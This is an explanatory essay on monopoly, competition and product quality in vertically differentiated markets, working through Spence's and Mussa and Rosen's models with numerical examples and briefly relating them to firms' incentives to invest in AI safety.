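# Monopoly, Competition and Product Quality: What Vertical Differentiation Models Say, and What They Predict for AI Safety

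## What is product quality in these models, and what would the best level be?

In a vertically differentiated market, products differ in quality and all buyers agree on which one is better, but they disagree about how much extra the better one is worth. Since the 1970s, economists have used models of such markets to study what quality a profit-seeking firm will choose, and how far that is from the level that would be best for buyers and the firm together. Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) studies a monopolist that sets both the price and the quality of its product. Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) studies one that sells a range of versions, from basic to luxurious. Mussa and Rosen's model has since become the standard one, and Amir, Gama and Maret think it has eclipsed Spence's, which their *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (2019) revives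 to study green goods.

Researchers now apply standard models from industrial organisation to AI safety because, as Tsoy (2026) argues in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the companies that build and use AI models consider profit when deciding how much to spend on safety. Treating safety as a quality in this sense assumes that buyers can see it and want it.

### Better, or only different

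Economists call two products vertically differentiated if every buyer would choose the same one at equal prices. For example, if two light bulbs give identical light but one lasts twice as long, nobody would pick the short-lived bulb at the same price. Products are horizontally differentiated if, at equal prices, some buyers would choose one and some the other. Machado's *Product Differentiation* gives students the example of Pepsi and Coca-Cola.

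The condition about equal prices matters because many people buy the worse bulb in shops, where it is cheaper. Gabszewicz and Thisse (1986), in *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products*, point out that a low-quality product survives only because of its low price, and that its buyers are people who are reluctant to spend much on that kind of good, either because they have lower incomes or because they care less about it.

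Gabszewicz and Thisse, who credit the distinction between horizontal and vertical differentiation to a 1979 work by Lancaster, give an example showing that it can depend on where sellers are relative to their customers, even when the products are identical. Two shops on a road sell the same goods to people who live along it. If both shops stand among the houses, each resident prefers the nearer one, which is not the same shop for everyone, so the differentiation is horizontal. If a zoning rule moves both shops past the last house on the same side of the village, the same shop is nearer for every resident, so they all prefer it and the differentiation is vertical.

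Most real products mix traits that everyone ranks alike with traits that people rank differently. Schmutzler (2024), in *Hotelling Meets Shaked and Sutton*, writes a buyer's valuation as the sum of an objective part, such as durability, and a subjective part, such as style. If everyone values coat A's extra durability at $100, and the buyer who most prefers coat B's style values it at $60 more than A's, then every buyer chooses A at equal prices. If that buyer values B's style at $150 more, some buyers choose B and the coats are horizontally differentiated, even though everyone agrees that A lasts longer. Products are vertically differentiated only when the agreed advantage outweighs the strongest contrary taste in the market. This is far from certain for AI safety, where a filter that protects one user may obstruct another.

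The lecture notes *Production Differentiation* suggest that, where the better product costs more to make, the test should compare products priced at the cost of making one more unit of each. This would reclassify the goods in the standard case, Mussa and Rosen's model, as horizontally differentiated, because buyers with different tastes choose different versions across the whole line when each sells at what it costs to make. The equal-price test keeps vertical and horizontal differentiation separate.

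### What buyers will pay, and what one price shows

Quality is a single number, q, and a higher q means a better product. Each buyer has a taste for quality, θ (theta), which is how much that buyer will pay for one more unit of quality. Mussa and Rosen assume that each buyer buys one unit of the product or none, and that its price is a small part of the buyer's spending. A buyer will then pay up to θ times q for the product. The price is p, and the firm sells x units.

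The units of q are arbitrary. Mussa and Rosen note that quality can be measured on a different scale if willingness to pay flattens as quality rises, provided that it flattens along the same curve for everyone. It might flatten because the tenth improvement to a product may be worth less than the first. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses a more concrete scale, linking the quality of a language model to the range of tasks for which people can use it.

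An example with five buyers and a bicycle helmet illustrates the rest. The helmet has a quality of 10, sells for $60, and costs $25 to make.

| Buyer | Taste for quality (θ) | Willingness to pay (θ × 10) | Surplus at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $10 | $100 | $40 |
| Ben | $8 | $80 | $20 |
| Carl | $6 | $60 | $0 |
| Dee | $3 | $30 | does not buy |
| Eve | $1 | $10 | does not buy |

Demand is the number of people whose willingness to pay is at least the price, here three. It falls when the price rises and grows when quality rises. Consumer surplus is the total difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay, here $60. Profit is three buyers times a margin of $35, or $105. Welfare is consumer surplus plus profit, or $165.

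The price cancels out of that sum. At $50 the same three people would buy, consumer surplus would be $90 and profit $75, and welfare would still be $165. Price affects welfare only when it changes who buys, because otherwise it just moves money between buyer and seller. Welfare also gives every dollar equal weight, whoever holds it. Since a high θ may come from a high income, this can give richer buyers' preferences more weight, and anyone who uses welfare to define the best quality accepts that weighting.

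Carl is the marginal buyer, the one who is just willing to buy at the current price and quality. Ann and Ben are inframarginal, meaning they would have bought at a higher price. If the maker raises the helmet's quality from 10 to 11, it can charge $66 and still sell three helmets. The extra $6 is Carl's valuation of the improvement, since the maker would lose him by charging any more. Ann values the same improvement at $10 and Ben at $8, so the three buyers value it at $8 on average. The sales figures don't show this average, because the maker would sell the same three helmets at $66 even if Ann valued the improvement at $50.

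Spence attributed the market's failure over quality to the fact that prices do not reveal how much inframarginal buyers value quality. A regulator has the same problem, because it needs the average valuation over all buyers to judge whether a product is good enough. In principle, a seller could learn the missing valuations by trying many prices at each of several qualities and observing who stops buying. A seller that offers one quality at one price learns only about the marginal buyer, whose valuation a monopolist uses to set quality.

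### Two kinds of cost, and the planner's rule

Economists define the best quality as the one chosen by a planner who knows every buyer's taste and sets quality and output to maximize welfare. The planner's choice depends on how the cost of quality arises.

Some kinds of quality add to the cost of every unit. An airbag, for example, has to go into each car. Mussa and Rosen assume this kind of cost. In their model, the cost per unit of a given quality is the same however many units the firm makes, and each further step in quality costs more than the one before. Other kinds of quality cost money only once. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, contrast the car maker with a software developer, who pays up front to build a program of a certain quality and can then copy it at almost no cost. This development cost rises with quality but does not depend on the number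 of copies.

Take the unit cost first, and let a helmet of quality q cost q²/4 dollars, which gives the $25 above. At a quality of 10, a small improvement costs $5 per helmet for each unit of quality added. Three helmets make $15. The same improvement is worth $10 to Ann, $8 to Ben and $6 to Carl, $24 in all, so the planner makes it, and goes on making improvements until the cost of the next one has caught up with its value. Both sides of the comparison grow with the number of helmets, so that number cancels, and the rule becomes

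marginal unit cost of quality = average valuation of quality among the buyers.

In the example the average is $8, and the marginal unit cost reaches $8 at a quality of 16, where a helmet costs $64 to make. If the planner also sets the price at $64, Ann, Ben and Carl buy. Dee does not, which is right because a helmet is worth only $48 to her. Welfare rises from $165 to $192.

If the planner can make several helmets instead of one for everyone, it should give each buyer the quality at which the marginal unit cost equals that buyer's own θ, not the average θ. Ann's helmet would then have a quality of 20, Carl's 12 and Eve's 2, and welfare would be $210. Mussa and Rosen show that a competitive market with free entry produces this assignment without a planner, because competition pushes the price of each version down to its unit cost and buyers then pick the version that suits them.

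Now let the five people want a word processor instead, with the same tastes, and let its development cost be q² dollars. Since another copy costs nothing, there is no reason to leave out Dee or Eve, however little they would pay. Nor is there any reason to hand them a lesser version. Dall’Ara and Sartori describe how a basic subscriber to a program like Microsoft Word receives the same code as a premium subscriber, with some functions switched off; their planner would leave everything on, because switching a function off saves nothing and takes something away from a user. The planner therefore builds one program for everybody, and one improvement serves all five at once. The rule is now

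marginal development cost of quality = the sum of all buyers' valuations of quality.

The sum is $28, and the marginal development cost, 2q, equals $28 at a quality of 14. Dall'Ara and Sartori state the rule with an average instead of a sum, but the two are equal in their model because they scale the population to a size of one.

If the mix of tastes stays the same, a larger market raises the best quality of the word processor but not of the helmet. If the five buyers became ten, two with each taste, the average valuation would stay the same, and the best single helmet would still have a quality of 16. The sum of the valuations would double, and so would the best quality of the word processor, from 14 to 28. Serving people with little interest in quality lowers the best quality of the helmet but raises that of the word processor. If the planner had to supply Dee with the common helmet, the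 average would fall to $6.75 and the best quality to 13.5, whereas her $3 slightly raises the best quality of the word processor.

Many products, including language models, have both kinds of cost. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which applies Mussa and Rosen's notion of quality to chatbot subscriptions, assumes that better answers take more computation each time a user asks a question. Tsoy assumes that the cost of safety training grows with the amount of training data and not with use, so for the provider it works like a development cost. When a product has both kinds of cost, the planner improves quality until the marginal development cost, plus the marginal unit cost times the number of units, equals the sum of the valuations of everyone it serves.

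All of these sums include only buyers and take each buyer's valuation at face value. Amir and colleagues acknowledge both restrictions in their work on green goods. They assume that consumers, firm and planner all perceive quality correctly, which sets aside the problem of hidden quality. They also leave environmental damage out of welfare, partly on the grounds that buyers may already count it in what they are willing to pay, but they concede that this assumption is not commonly met. Leaving out harm to others hardly matters for a helmet, which protects the person who pays for it. But better brakes on a car also protect pedestrians. A planner who counted this external harm, meaning harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller, would add the pedestrians' valuation to the drivers' and choose better brakes than under either rule above.

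## Why does a monopolist set quality for the marginal buyer?

The helmet maker could charge only $6 more for a better helmet because that was all Carl would pay for the improvement, however much more it was worth to Ann and Ben. Any firm that sells one version at one price faces this limit, so it compares what the marginal buyer would pay for an improvement with what the improvement costs.

Spence worked out the consequences in 1975, and Sheshinski extended the analysis a year later in the journal *Economica*. They found that a monopolist can make its product either too good or not good enough, depending on how the marginal buyer differs from the other buyers.

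### The monopolist's condition and the planner's

Buyers can be ranked by how much they would pay for the product, from most to least. To sell x units of quality q, the firm has to set the price that the xth buyer is just willing to pay. Economists call this price inverse demand and write it P(x, q). It falls as x rises, because each further buyer would pay less, and it rises with q.

Let v(x, q) be the amount by which the price can go up, with sales still at x, when quality goes up by one small unit. This is the marginal buyer's valuation of quality, which was $6 in Carl's case. The firm's profit is x · P(x, q) minus its total cost, and it improves the product until one more improvement would add as much to cost as to revenue:

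x · v(x, q) = marginal cost of quality.

For three helmets the left-hand side is three times $6, or $18. The planner adds up the valuations of everyone in the line as far as the last buyer:

∫₀ˣ v(t, q) dt = marginal cost of quality,

where t is a buyer's place in the line. For the helmets this sum is $24. Both conditions hold for unit costs and for development costs, as long as "marginal cost of quality" means the cost of improving everything the firm sells.

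The right-hand sides are the same, so any disagreement between monopolist and planner about the quality of a given number of units comes from the left. The planner's sum equals x times the average valuation of quality. For a given output, the monopolist therefore underprovides quality if the average buyer values it more than the marginal buyer does, and overprovides it if the marginal buyer values it more. It is enough for underprovision that the valuation of quality falls all the way along the line from the keenest buyer to the last, and enough for overprovision that it rises all the way. The direction is given by the sign of a cross-derivative, the rate at which v changes with x.

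The line can also consist of units bought by identical people. To justify measuring welfare by consumer surplus, Sheshinski assumed identical consumers who each decide how many units to buy. A household may care a great deal about the purity of the first litres of water it uses, which it drinks, and hardly at all about the last, which go on the garden. The water company's price per litre reflects only what purity is worth in the garden. The distortion disappears if identical customers each buy a single unit, because the marginal buyer is then also the average one. Ellison notes in *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that a monopolist facing such a population chooses the optimal quality.

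### A product that is not good enough

Suppose that tastes for quality θ are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a population of size one, and that a buyer with taste θ values a product of quality q at θq. The firm pays a development cost of q²/2 and nothing for further copies. If a share x of the population buys, the marginal buyer has taste 1 − x, and the price is P = (1 − x)q. The marginal buyer's valuation of quality, 1 − x, falls as x rises, because in this market people value the product only to the extent that they value quality.

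The monopolist's profit is x(1 − x)q − q²/2. At any quality, profit is greatest when x = 0.5, so half the population buys and the marginal buyer values quality at 0.5. The monopolist's condition then gives q = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the price is 0.125.

Suppose a planner chooses quality but keeps sales at half the population. The buyers' tastes run from 0.5 to 1, so their average valuation is 0.75, and the planner sets q = 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The monopolist's quality is a third lower. A planner who can also choose how many people to serve will serve everyone, since copies cost nothing. The average valuation drops to 0.5, but twice as many people benefit from each improvement, so the best quality rises to 0.5, twice the monopolist's.

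The shortfall does not depend on tastes being evenly spread. Dall'Ara and Sartori prove that, with a development cost and free copies, the top quality a monopolist develops is below the planner's for a very general class of tastes. When value is simply θq, the monopolist's gain from each extra unit of quality is the marginal buyer's valuation multiplied by the number of buyers. This cannot exceed the sum of the buyers' valuations, because every buyer values quality at least as much as the marginal buyer does. The planner counts that whole sum, plus the valuations of the people the monopolist leaves out.

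### A product that is too good

The result reverses when the people who most need a product care least about its quality. An accountant must have tax-filing software, however clumsy it is, while a household that could fill in the paper form instead will pay only for software that is pleasant to use. Let inverse demand be P = (1 − x) + xq, for qualities below 1. The first buyer in line would pay 1 for the software at any quality, and the last would pay only q. The buyer at position x now values an extra unit of quality at x, so buyers further down the line value quality more. Let the development cost be q².

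The monopolist chooses quality so that x · x = 2q, or q = x²/2. It chooses output so that one more sale would add nothing to revenue, which means 1 − 2x + 2xq = 0. Substituting the first condition into the second gives 1 − 2x + x³ = 0. Both x ≈ 0.618 and x = 1 solve this equation, but profit is higher at x ≈ 0.618, where quality is about 0.19 and the price is 0.5.

At that output the average valuation of quality is x/2, half the marginal buyer's, so a planner would choose a quality of about 0.095. The monopolist chooses twice that. The extra quality attracts undecided households, but the accountants, who hardly notice it, pay for it too. Whether an AI developer would also provide too much safety depends on how much its least committed customers value safety compared with the others.

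A planner who can choose both quality and output again serves everyone. The valuations then add up to 0.5, so the best quality solves 0.5 = 2q, which gives 0.25. The monopolist's program is therefore of higher quality than is best for the number of people it serves, but of lower quality than the one a planner would give to everybody.

| Market | Who chooses | Share served (x) | Quality (q) | Welfare |
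|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenest buyers care most about quality | Monopolist | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| | Planner, output fixed | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.070 |
| | Planner, free choice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Keenest buyers care least about quality | Monopolist | 0.618 | 0.19 | 0.427 |
| | Planner, output fixed | 0.618 | 0.095 | 0.436 |
| | Planner, free choice | 1 | 0.25 | 0.563 |

### Distortion at given output and distortion overall

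In both markets, most of the lost welfare comes from people the monopolist does not serve. Correcting quality alone recovers an eighth of the loss in the first market and less than a tenth in the second.

Worse, the correction is calculated for current sales, which the firm has no reason to maintain. Suppose a regulator correctly finds that the tax program's quality is twice what it should be at current output and orders the firm to cut it to 0.095. The monopolist's most profitable price in this market is 0.5 whatever the quality, so it charges the same for a worse program and some households stop buying. The share of households served falls from 0.618 to 0.553, and welfare falls from 0.427 to 0.405.

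The two comparisons give different results in the helmet example. With a unit cost of q²/4, a monopolist that sells one model earns the most by selling only to Ann and Ben. Ben is then the marginal buyer, with a taste of $8, so the helmet has a quality of 16 and sells for $128. For those two customers, a planner would choose a quality of 18, because their average taste is $9. If the planner sells one model to the whole market, including Carl, the best quality is 16, the same as the monopolist's. But under the monopolist, Carl goes without a helmet that would cost $64 to make and is worth $96 to him.

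Ellison gives two general reasons why a monopolist's quality differs from the planner's, and they often work in opposite directions. The monopolist looks at the marginal buyer, which makes quality too low for the buyers it has. It also serves fewer people, and because these are the buyers who want high quality, this pushes quality up. That is the case for the helmet, where quality has a unit cost. If quality had a development cost instead, serving fewer people would lower it further, as in the first example, because there would be fewer buyers whose combined valuations could justify the cost of an improvement. Even if everyone valued quality equally, so that the monopolist chose the right quality for its own output, it would still develop too poor a product, because it would sell too few copies to justify a better one.

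Amir and colleagues report that when the valuation of quality falls along the line, Sheshinski could rule out only one overall outcome, in which the monopolist charges less than the planner for a better product. The monopolist may charge more for a worse product, more for a better one, or less for a worse one. Nobody had produced an example of the last case, so Amir and colleagues constructed one. Quality can lie anywhere from 1 to 3, a unit costs the square of its quality, and demand is p raised to the power −(1 + 1/q). The monopolist picks the lowest quality, 1, and charges 2, while the planner picks the highest quality, 3, and charges 9. The monopolist charges twice its unit cost and the planner sells at cost, so checking whether the monopolist's price is above the planner's would not reveal its monopoly power.

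Spence has a firmer result for markets in which the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent, depends on quality but not on price. In these markets, the monopolist provides too little quality overall if better quality makes buyers less sensitive to price, and too much if it makes them more sensitive. Amir and colleagues point out that this holds only if the monopolist's choice lies strictly between the lowest and highest feasible quality. They give a case that satisfies Spence's condition for underprovision, but in which the monopolist and the planner both choose the highest feasible quality.

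Economists made a similar mistake about platforms such as card networks, where each user's benefit depends on how many others join. Weyl's *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* applied Spence's reasoning to them, arguing that a profit-seeking platform considers how extra participants benefit its marginal users but ignores how they benefit the rest. In a comment, Tan and Wright (2018) objected that Weyl had misstated his key formulas comparing private and socially optimal prices. They argued that the formulas explain the platform's incentive to change a price slightly, and that the total distortion "can be very different". Tan's *Pricing distortions in multi-sided platforms* identifies further distortions, one of which can exactly offset Spence's, and gives an example in which a monopoly platform charges users on both sides less than a planner would.

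### What prices leave out

Correcting the quality distortion, even at a given output, requires knowing buyers' average valuation of quality, which can't be worked out from sales. Suppose that in the first example we change the tastes of the half of the population who buy and leave the bottom half as it was. In one version, all the buyers have a taste of 0.5. In another, four-fifths of them have a taste of 0.5 and the remaining fifth have a taste of 2. In both versions, as in the original market, the monopolist sells a product of quality 0.25 to half the population for 0.125. (In the second version, raising the price to sell only to the buyers with a taste of 2, a tenth of the population, would bring in less revenue.) With sales held at half the population, the planner's quality is 0.25 in the first version, 0.4 in the second and 0.375 in the original. An observer with perfect records of price,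 sales and quality therefore could not tell a market with no quality distortion from one in which quality is well below the planner's level.

A regulator could respond by controlling the price and leaving quality to the firm. Spence showed that the firm then sets quality too low for that price, whatever consumers' tastes. If the firm cannot charge more for a better product, it profits from an improvement only through the additional customers it attracts, so it ignores the benefit to existing customers. Amir and colleagues point out that many prices are fixed for a time without any regulator, such as the prices of cinema tickets, basic haircuts and an hour of a lawyer's work.

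The loss of quality can outweigh the gain from a lower price. In the first example, if a regulator caps the price at half the monopoly level, the firm cuts quality from 0.25 to about 0.16. The share of people who buy rises from 50 to 60 percent, but welfare falls from 0.063 to 0.054, and buyers as a group are worse off too. No cap raises welfare in this market. At a fixed price p, the firm's best quality satisfies q³ = p², which makes welfare q/2 − q². This is greatest at q = 0.25, the quality the unregulated monopolist chooses. A cap could help with other costs and tastes, but the example shows why price regulators tend to end up regulating quality as well. Beil, Kaserman and Ford (1995), in *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation*, trace the result to a footnote in Spence's article and report that people have used it to justify extending controls to quality in some regulated industries.

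Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation, which limits a firm's profit to a percentage of the capital it has invested, might be attractive when firms can vary quality. The firm can earn more by investing more. If improving quality takes capital, for example for thicker pipes or spare generators, the firm therefore has a reason to do it regardless of what the marginal buyer would pay, and the regulator doesn't need to know how much any buyer values the improvement.

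Later work supports the suggestion under certain conditions. Besanko (1988), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Product Variety*, studied a monopolist that sells different qualities to different customers. Under what he considered plausible technological conditions, the regulation raised quality for every customer, in some cases above the optimum. Consumer surplus always rose, and so did welfare if the regulator set the allowed return close to what the monopolist would have earned anyway. But the direction of the effect depends on technology. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) finds that the regulation raises quality for all buyers if the better goods are the capital-intensive ones, and lowers it for all of them if the cheaper goods are. Pflum, who writes about health care, doubts that a regulator could apply the system there, because patients differ so much that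 a provider can easily disguise what it spent on each of them.

Taxes and subsidies could in theory reach the full optimum. Amir and colleagues, adapting a scheme that Ebert and von dem Hagen proposed in 1998, find that this takes two instruments. A subsidy on purchases corrects the monopolist's restricted sales, and a separate subsidy or tax corrects quality. Whether the second should be a subsidy or a tax depends on whether, at the optimum, an improvement adds more to the unit cost than it is worth to the marginal buyer. To work that out, the regulator would again need to know the valuations it cannot observe.

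### Benefits that demand does not record

All of this assumes that buyers' willingness to pay captures everything they get from quality, and that a regulator who knew the whole demand curve would know enough. Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, argues that Spence and Sheshinski specified preferences incompletely. In his account, people usually consume quality and quantity together, so the pleasure of eating cheese is the quality of each bite times the number of bites. But people may also value quality regardless of how much they consume, which he calls an autonomous taste for quality. In his example, a household notices water pressure whenever it runs a tap, but it also values high pressure in case of fire, and that benefit is the same however much water it uses. Raising the pressure for fire-fighting may not change how much water anyone buys at a given price.

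Since this benefit does not affect purchases, it is missing from the demand curve and from the area under it, which economists use to measure consumer surplus. Calculating that surplus by integrating demand leaves an unknown constant. Sibly notes that Sheshinski mentioned the constant but did not consider that it might vary with quality. If it does, the cross-derivative test can give the wrong answer. When the valuation of quality rises along the line, Spence's analysis implies that the monopolist provides too much quality for its output. Including the missing benefit may reverse that conclusion. In Sibly's extreme case, where people value quality for its own sake but buy no more because of it, the monopolist chooses the quality that makes its output cheapest to produce, and the efficient quality is higher under most ordinary assumptions about cost.

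How much this matters depends on the product. A helmet benefits only its buyer, so the demand curve for helmets reflects their value. The objection applies to utilities and other shared systems, where demand leaves out benefits to the firm's own customers, much as demand for brakes leaves out benefits to pedestrians.

Sibly also objects that the cross-derivative is hard to use in practice. It shows whether quality is too low or too high only if it has the same sign for all buyers, which is not true of many realistic demand curves, and nobody observes its value for inframarginal buyers. He proposes asking instead whether consumer surplus would rise if quality rose and output stayed the same. If it would at the monopolist's output, quality is too low for that output. Concluding that quality is too low overall requires a further condition, for example that producing more does not raise the cost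 of improving quality.

He therefore suggests that a regulator could first get the firm to produce the efficient output, then survey customers to find out whether quality should be higher or lower than the firm chooses at that output. The regulator would not have to know the rest of the demand curve, though it would still need a total over all customers. It would also have to trust their answers, and Amir and colleagues mention recent evidence on green products that people in surveys tend to overstate what they are willing to pay. A regulator that relied on such answers could order more quality than customers want.

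## Why does a monopolist lower the quality of its cheaper versions?

A firm with a single version can charge no more for an improvement than its marginal buyer will pay. A firm with several versions could hope to give each buyer a suitable quality and charge each accordingly. In Mussa and Rosen's model, the monopolist knows how tastes for quality are spread across the market but not which customer has which taste, so it posts a menu of qualities and prices and lets people choose. Economists call this screening, because buyers' choices reveal their tastes. Every buyer except the one with the strongest taste for quality gets a worse product than they would buy in a competitive market.

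### Two buyers and two versions

Suppose a firm makes bicycle lights. Half of its customers are like Fay, who values each unit of quality at $2, and half are like Gus, who values each unit at $3. A light of quality q costs q²/2 dollars to make, so the marginal cost of quality is q. The best light for Fay therefore has a quality of 2, and the best for Gus has a quality of 3. In a competitive market, each would pay what their light costs to make, which is $2 for Fay and $4.50 for Gus.

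If the monopolist could tell Fay and Gus apart, it would sell them the same two lights at the most each would pay, $4 and $9, and make a total profit of $6.50. It would take all their surplus but would have no reason to change the quality of either light.

When the firm posts both offers in a shop, Gus buys the light meant for Fay. It is worth $6 to him and sells for $4, so he gains $2, whereas he would gain nothing from the better light at $9. To sell him the better light, the firm has to cut its price to $7. The $2 that Gus keeps is an information rent, the surplus a seller must leave to high-taste buyers so that they do not choose the cheaper version. The firm's profit is now $2 from Fay and $2.50 from Gus, or $4.50 in total.

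The rent depends on the quality of Fay's light. Gus values each unit of quality at $1 more than Fay does, so a light of quality 2 priced at the most she will pay would leave him $2 better off. If the firm lowers the quality of her light from 2 to 1.9, it can charge Gus 10 cents more. Fay will pay 20 cents less, but her light also costs 19.5 cents less to make, so the firm loses only half a cent on her. This loss is small because 2 is the best quality for Fay, where the last bit of quality costs about as much to make as it is worth to her. Later cuts lose more on Fay. Going from 1.1 to 1 loses 9.5 cents, and going from 1 to 0.9 would lose 10.5 cents, more than the 10 cents it would bring in from Gus. The firm therefore stops at a quality of 1. It charges $2 for Fay's light and $8 for Gus's, and earns $5.

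| Seller | Fay buys | Gus buys | Profit per pair | Buyers' surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive firms | 2 at $2 | 3 at $4.50 | $0 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Monopolist that recognises buyers | 2 at $4 | 3 at $9 | $6.50 | $0 | $6.50 |
| Monopolist with a menu, best qualities | 2 at $4 | 3 at $7 | $4.50 | $2 | $6.50 |
| Monopolist with a menu, most profitable | 1 at $2 | 3 at $8 | $5 | $1 | $6 |
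| Monopolist that serves only Gus | nothing | 3 at $9 | $4.50 | $0 | $4.50 |

Fay's light is poor even though raising its quality from 1 to 2 would cost $1.50 and be worth $2 to her, because the firm would then earn $1 less from Gus. A firm may even make its cheap version by degrading a finished high-quality one, which saves it nothing. Since the distortion is in the cheap version, remedies are designed to improve that version. *Monopoly and Quality Distortion* (Besanko, Donnenfeld and White, 1987) considers price ceilings and minimum quality standards.

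Although Gus gets the quality he would buy in a competitive market, he loses more from the monopoly than Fay does. His surplus drops from $4.50 to $1, and hers from $2 to nothing. Mussa and Rosen prove that in their model the loss of surplus always grows with the buyer's taste for quality.

### When the firm drops the cheap version

How far the firm lowers quality depends on how many buyers there are of each kind. With n₁ low-taste buyers and n₂ high-taste ones, the most profitable low version satisfies

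marginal unit cost of quality = θ₁ − (n₂/n₁)(θ₂ − θ₁).

In the bicycle light example, the cheap light's quality is therefore 2 − n₂/n₁. With one Gus for every four Fays, the quality is 1.75, close to the best level. With equal numbers, it is 1. With two Guses for every Fay, it falls to zero and the firm stops selling a cheap light, although each Fay would pay $4 for one that costs $2 to make. A wider gap in tastes also lowers the quality. If Gus's taste were $4 instead of $3, the firm would stop selling the cheap light even with equal numbers.

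### The rule for many tastes

Now let tastes vary continuously. Let F(θ) be the share of buyers with a taste of θ or less, and let f(θ) be the density, which measures how common tastes near θ are. The firm sells quality q(θ) to buyers with taste θ.

A buyer whose taste is slightly higher than θ can always buy the version meant for θ, and would value it more by the difference in tastes times q(θ). Surplus must therefore rise with taste at the rate q(θ). The firm can leave the lowest-taste buyer it serves, θ*, with no surplus, so a buyer with taste θ keeps

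z(θ) = ∫ q(s) ds, taken from θ* to θ.

This is the information rent in its general form, and it grows with the quality of every version below the buyer's own.

Suppose the firm improves the product by one unit for buyers in a narrow band of tastes around θ, of width d. There are about f(θ) · d of them, and each pays θ more. But the rent of everyone above the band rises by d, so the firm has to charge d less to each of the 1 − F(θ) buyers there. Dividing the net gain by the number of buyers in the band gives the marginal revenue from quality, and the firm sets this equal to marginal cost:

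C′(q(θ)) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

A competitive market would set C′(q) equal to θ. The subtracted term is the number of buyers above θ divided by the number at θ, and it corresponds to n₂/n₁ in the example with two kinds of cyclist.

If tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a unit of quality q costs q²/2 to make, the monopolist's rule becomes q = 2θ − 1, while competition would give q = θ. A buyer with a taste of 0.75 then gets a quality of 0.5 instead of 0.75. Marginal revenue is negative for tastes below 0.5, so the monopolist serves only half of the population, while a competitive market would serve everyone. At θ = 1 both rules give a quality of 1, because nobody has a higher taste and improving the top version therefore creates no rent for other buyers. Economists call this "no distortion at the top", and every buyer with a lower taste gets less than the efficient quality.

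The rule can also be impossible to follow. Marginal revenue may fall as θ rises if a stretch of tastes is rare, because few buyers in the stretch pay for an improvement, while the firm must give a discount to the relatively many above it. Maskin and Riley's *Monopoly with Incomplete Information* (1984) gives an example in which seven-eighths of buyers have tastes below 0.5, one-sixteenth have tastes between 0.5 and 0.75, and one-sixteenth have higher ones. With a unit cost of q²/2, the rule would assign a quality of about 0.27 to a buyer with a taste of 0.55 and only 0.21 to a buyer with a taste of 0.7. No set of prices can achieve that, because if the better version is worth its extra price to the first buyer, it is also worth it to the second. The monopolist instead sells one quality, 0.25, to everyone with tastes from 0.5 to 0.75, which Mussa and Rosen call bunching. The price of an extra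 unit of quality jumps from 0.50 to 0.75 at that point, so everyone whose taste is in between buys that quality. The rule then holds for the bunch on average, though not for each buyer in it.

### Spence's distortion and this one

The same rule follows from treating the product line as a series of small steps in quality, each sold separately. With evenly spread tastes and a unit cost of q²/2, the step at quality q costs q to make, and a share 1 − p of the population will buy it at a price of p. The profit on the step is (1 − p)(p − q), which is greatest at p = (1 + q)/2. The buyer just willing to take the step therefore has taste θ = (1 + q)/2, which rearranges to q = 2θ − 1. As Mussa and Rosen note, the monopolist restricts sales of each step just as a textbook monopolist restricts sales of a single good, so fewer people buy a given quality "or better" under monopoly.

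Each step has its own marginal buyer, as Spence's single product does, but the reasons for the distortion differ. Spence's monopolist responds only to the marginal buyer, so its quality may be too high or too low. Mussa and Rosen's monopolist could charge Fay the full value of a better light, but doesn't offer it because it would also tempt Gus, and this always pushes quality down. If all buyers had the same taste, there would be nobody to tempt and quality would be efficient. Mussa and Rosen use this to qualify Swan's 1970 result that a monopolist makes goods as durable as competing firms would. Swan assumed that all buyers value durability equally. If some buyers pay higher interest rates than others, or dislike shopping for replacements more, a monopolist can sell them versions that wear out at different speeds.

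Forcing the firm to sell only one version wouldn't necessarily make buyers better off. In the market with evenly spread tastes, a monopolist limited to one version would choose a quality of 2/3, charge 4/9 and serve a third of the population, and welfare would be 0.111. With a full line, it serves half the population and welfare is 0.125, compared with 0.167 under competition. In the bicycle market, a firm limited to one model would make Gus's light, and Fay would have none.

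### Quantity discounts

Maskin and Riley showed that the same mathematics describes a firm that sells one product in packages of different sizes to customers who want different amounts. The small package is too small, because its buyers would pay more for another unit than it costs to make, and the largest package is the right size. The firm keeps the small package small because a bigger one would tempt the heavy users to switch to it.

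Maskin and Riley also show that the price per unit always falls with package size among the largest packages, because the biggest customer pays only cost for the last unit while smaller customers pay more than cost for theirs. Under fairly mild further conditions, it falls over the whole range. They find that in a broad class of cases, charging more per unit for larger packages would be unprofitable even if it cost the firm nothing to stop customers from making several small purchases instead.

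Their result carries over to quality if quality is measured by what it costs to produce. A quantity discount then means that price rises proportionally less than cost. Fay's light costs $0.50 to make and sells for $2, four times its cost, while Gus's costs $4.50 and sells for $8, less than twice its cost. The firm earns $3.50 on Gus's light and only $1.50 on Fay's, although Fay's may look more overpriced because its percentage markup is higher.

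Maskin and Riley also let customers choose both how many units to buy and how good they should be. The monopolist then sells higher quality in larger packages. It gains nothing from having a separate discount schedule for each quality, because buyers differ in only one respect and the firm wants each kind of buyer to choose one particular combination of quantity and quality. Maskin and Riley acknowledge that much depends on buyers differing in only one respect, and that extending the theory to even two would not be easy.

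### Where the pattern fails

Sibly (2008) observes that Mussa and Rosen's results depend critically on limiting each buyer to one unit and on how their model orders buyers by utility. Changing either assumption can move the quality distortion to the top of the product line or reverse it.

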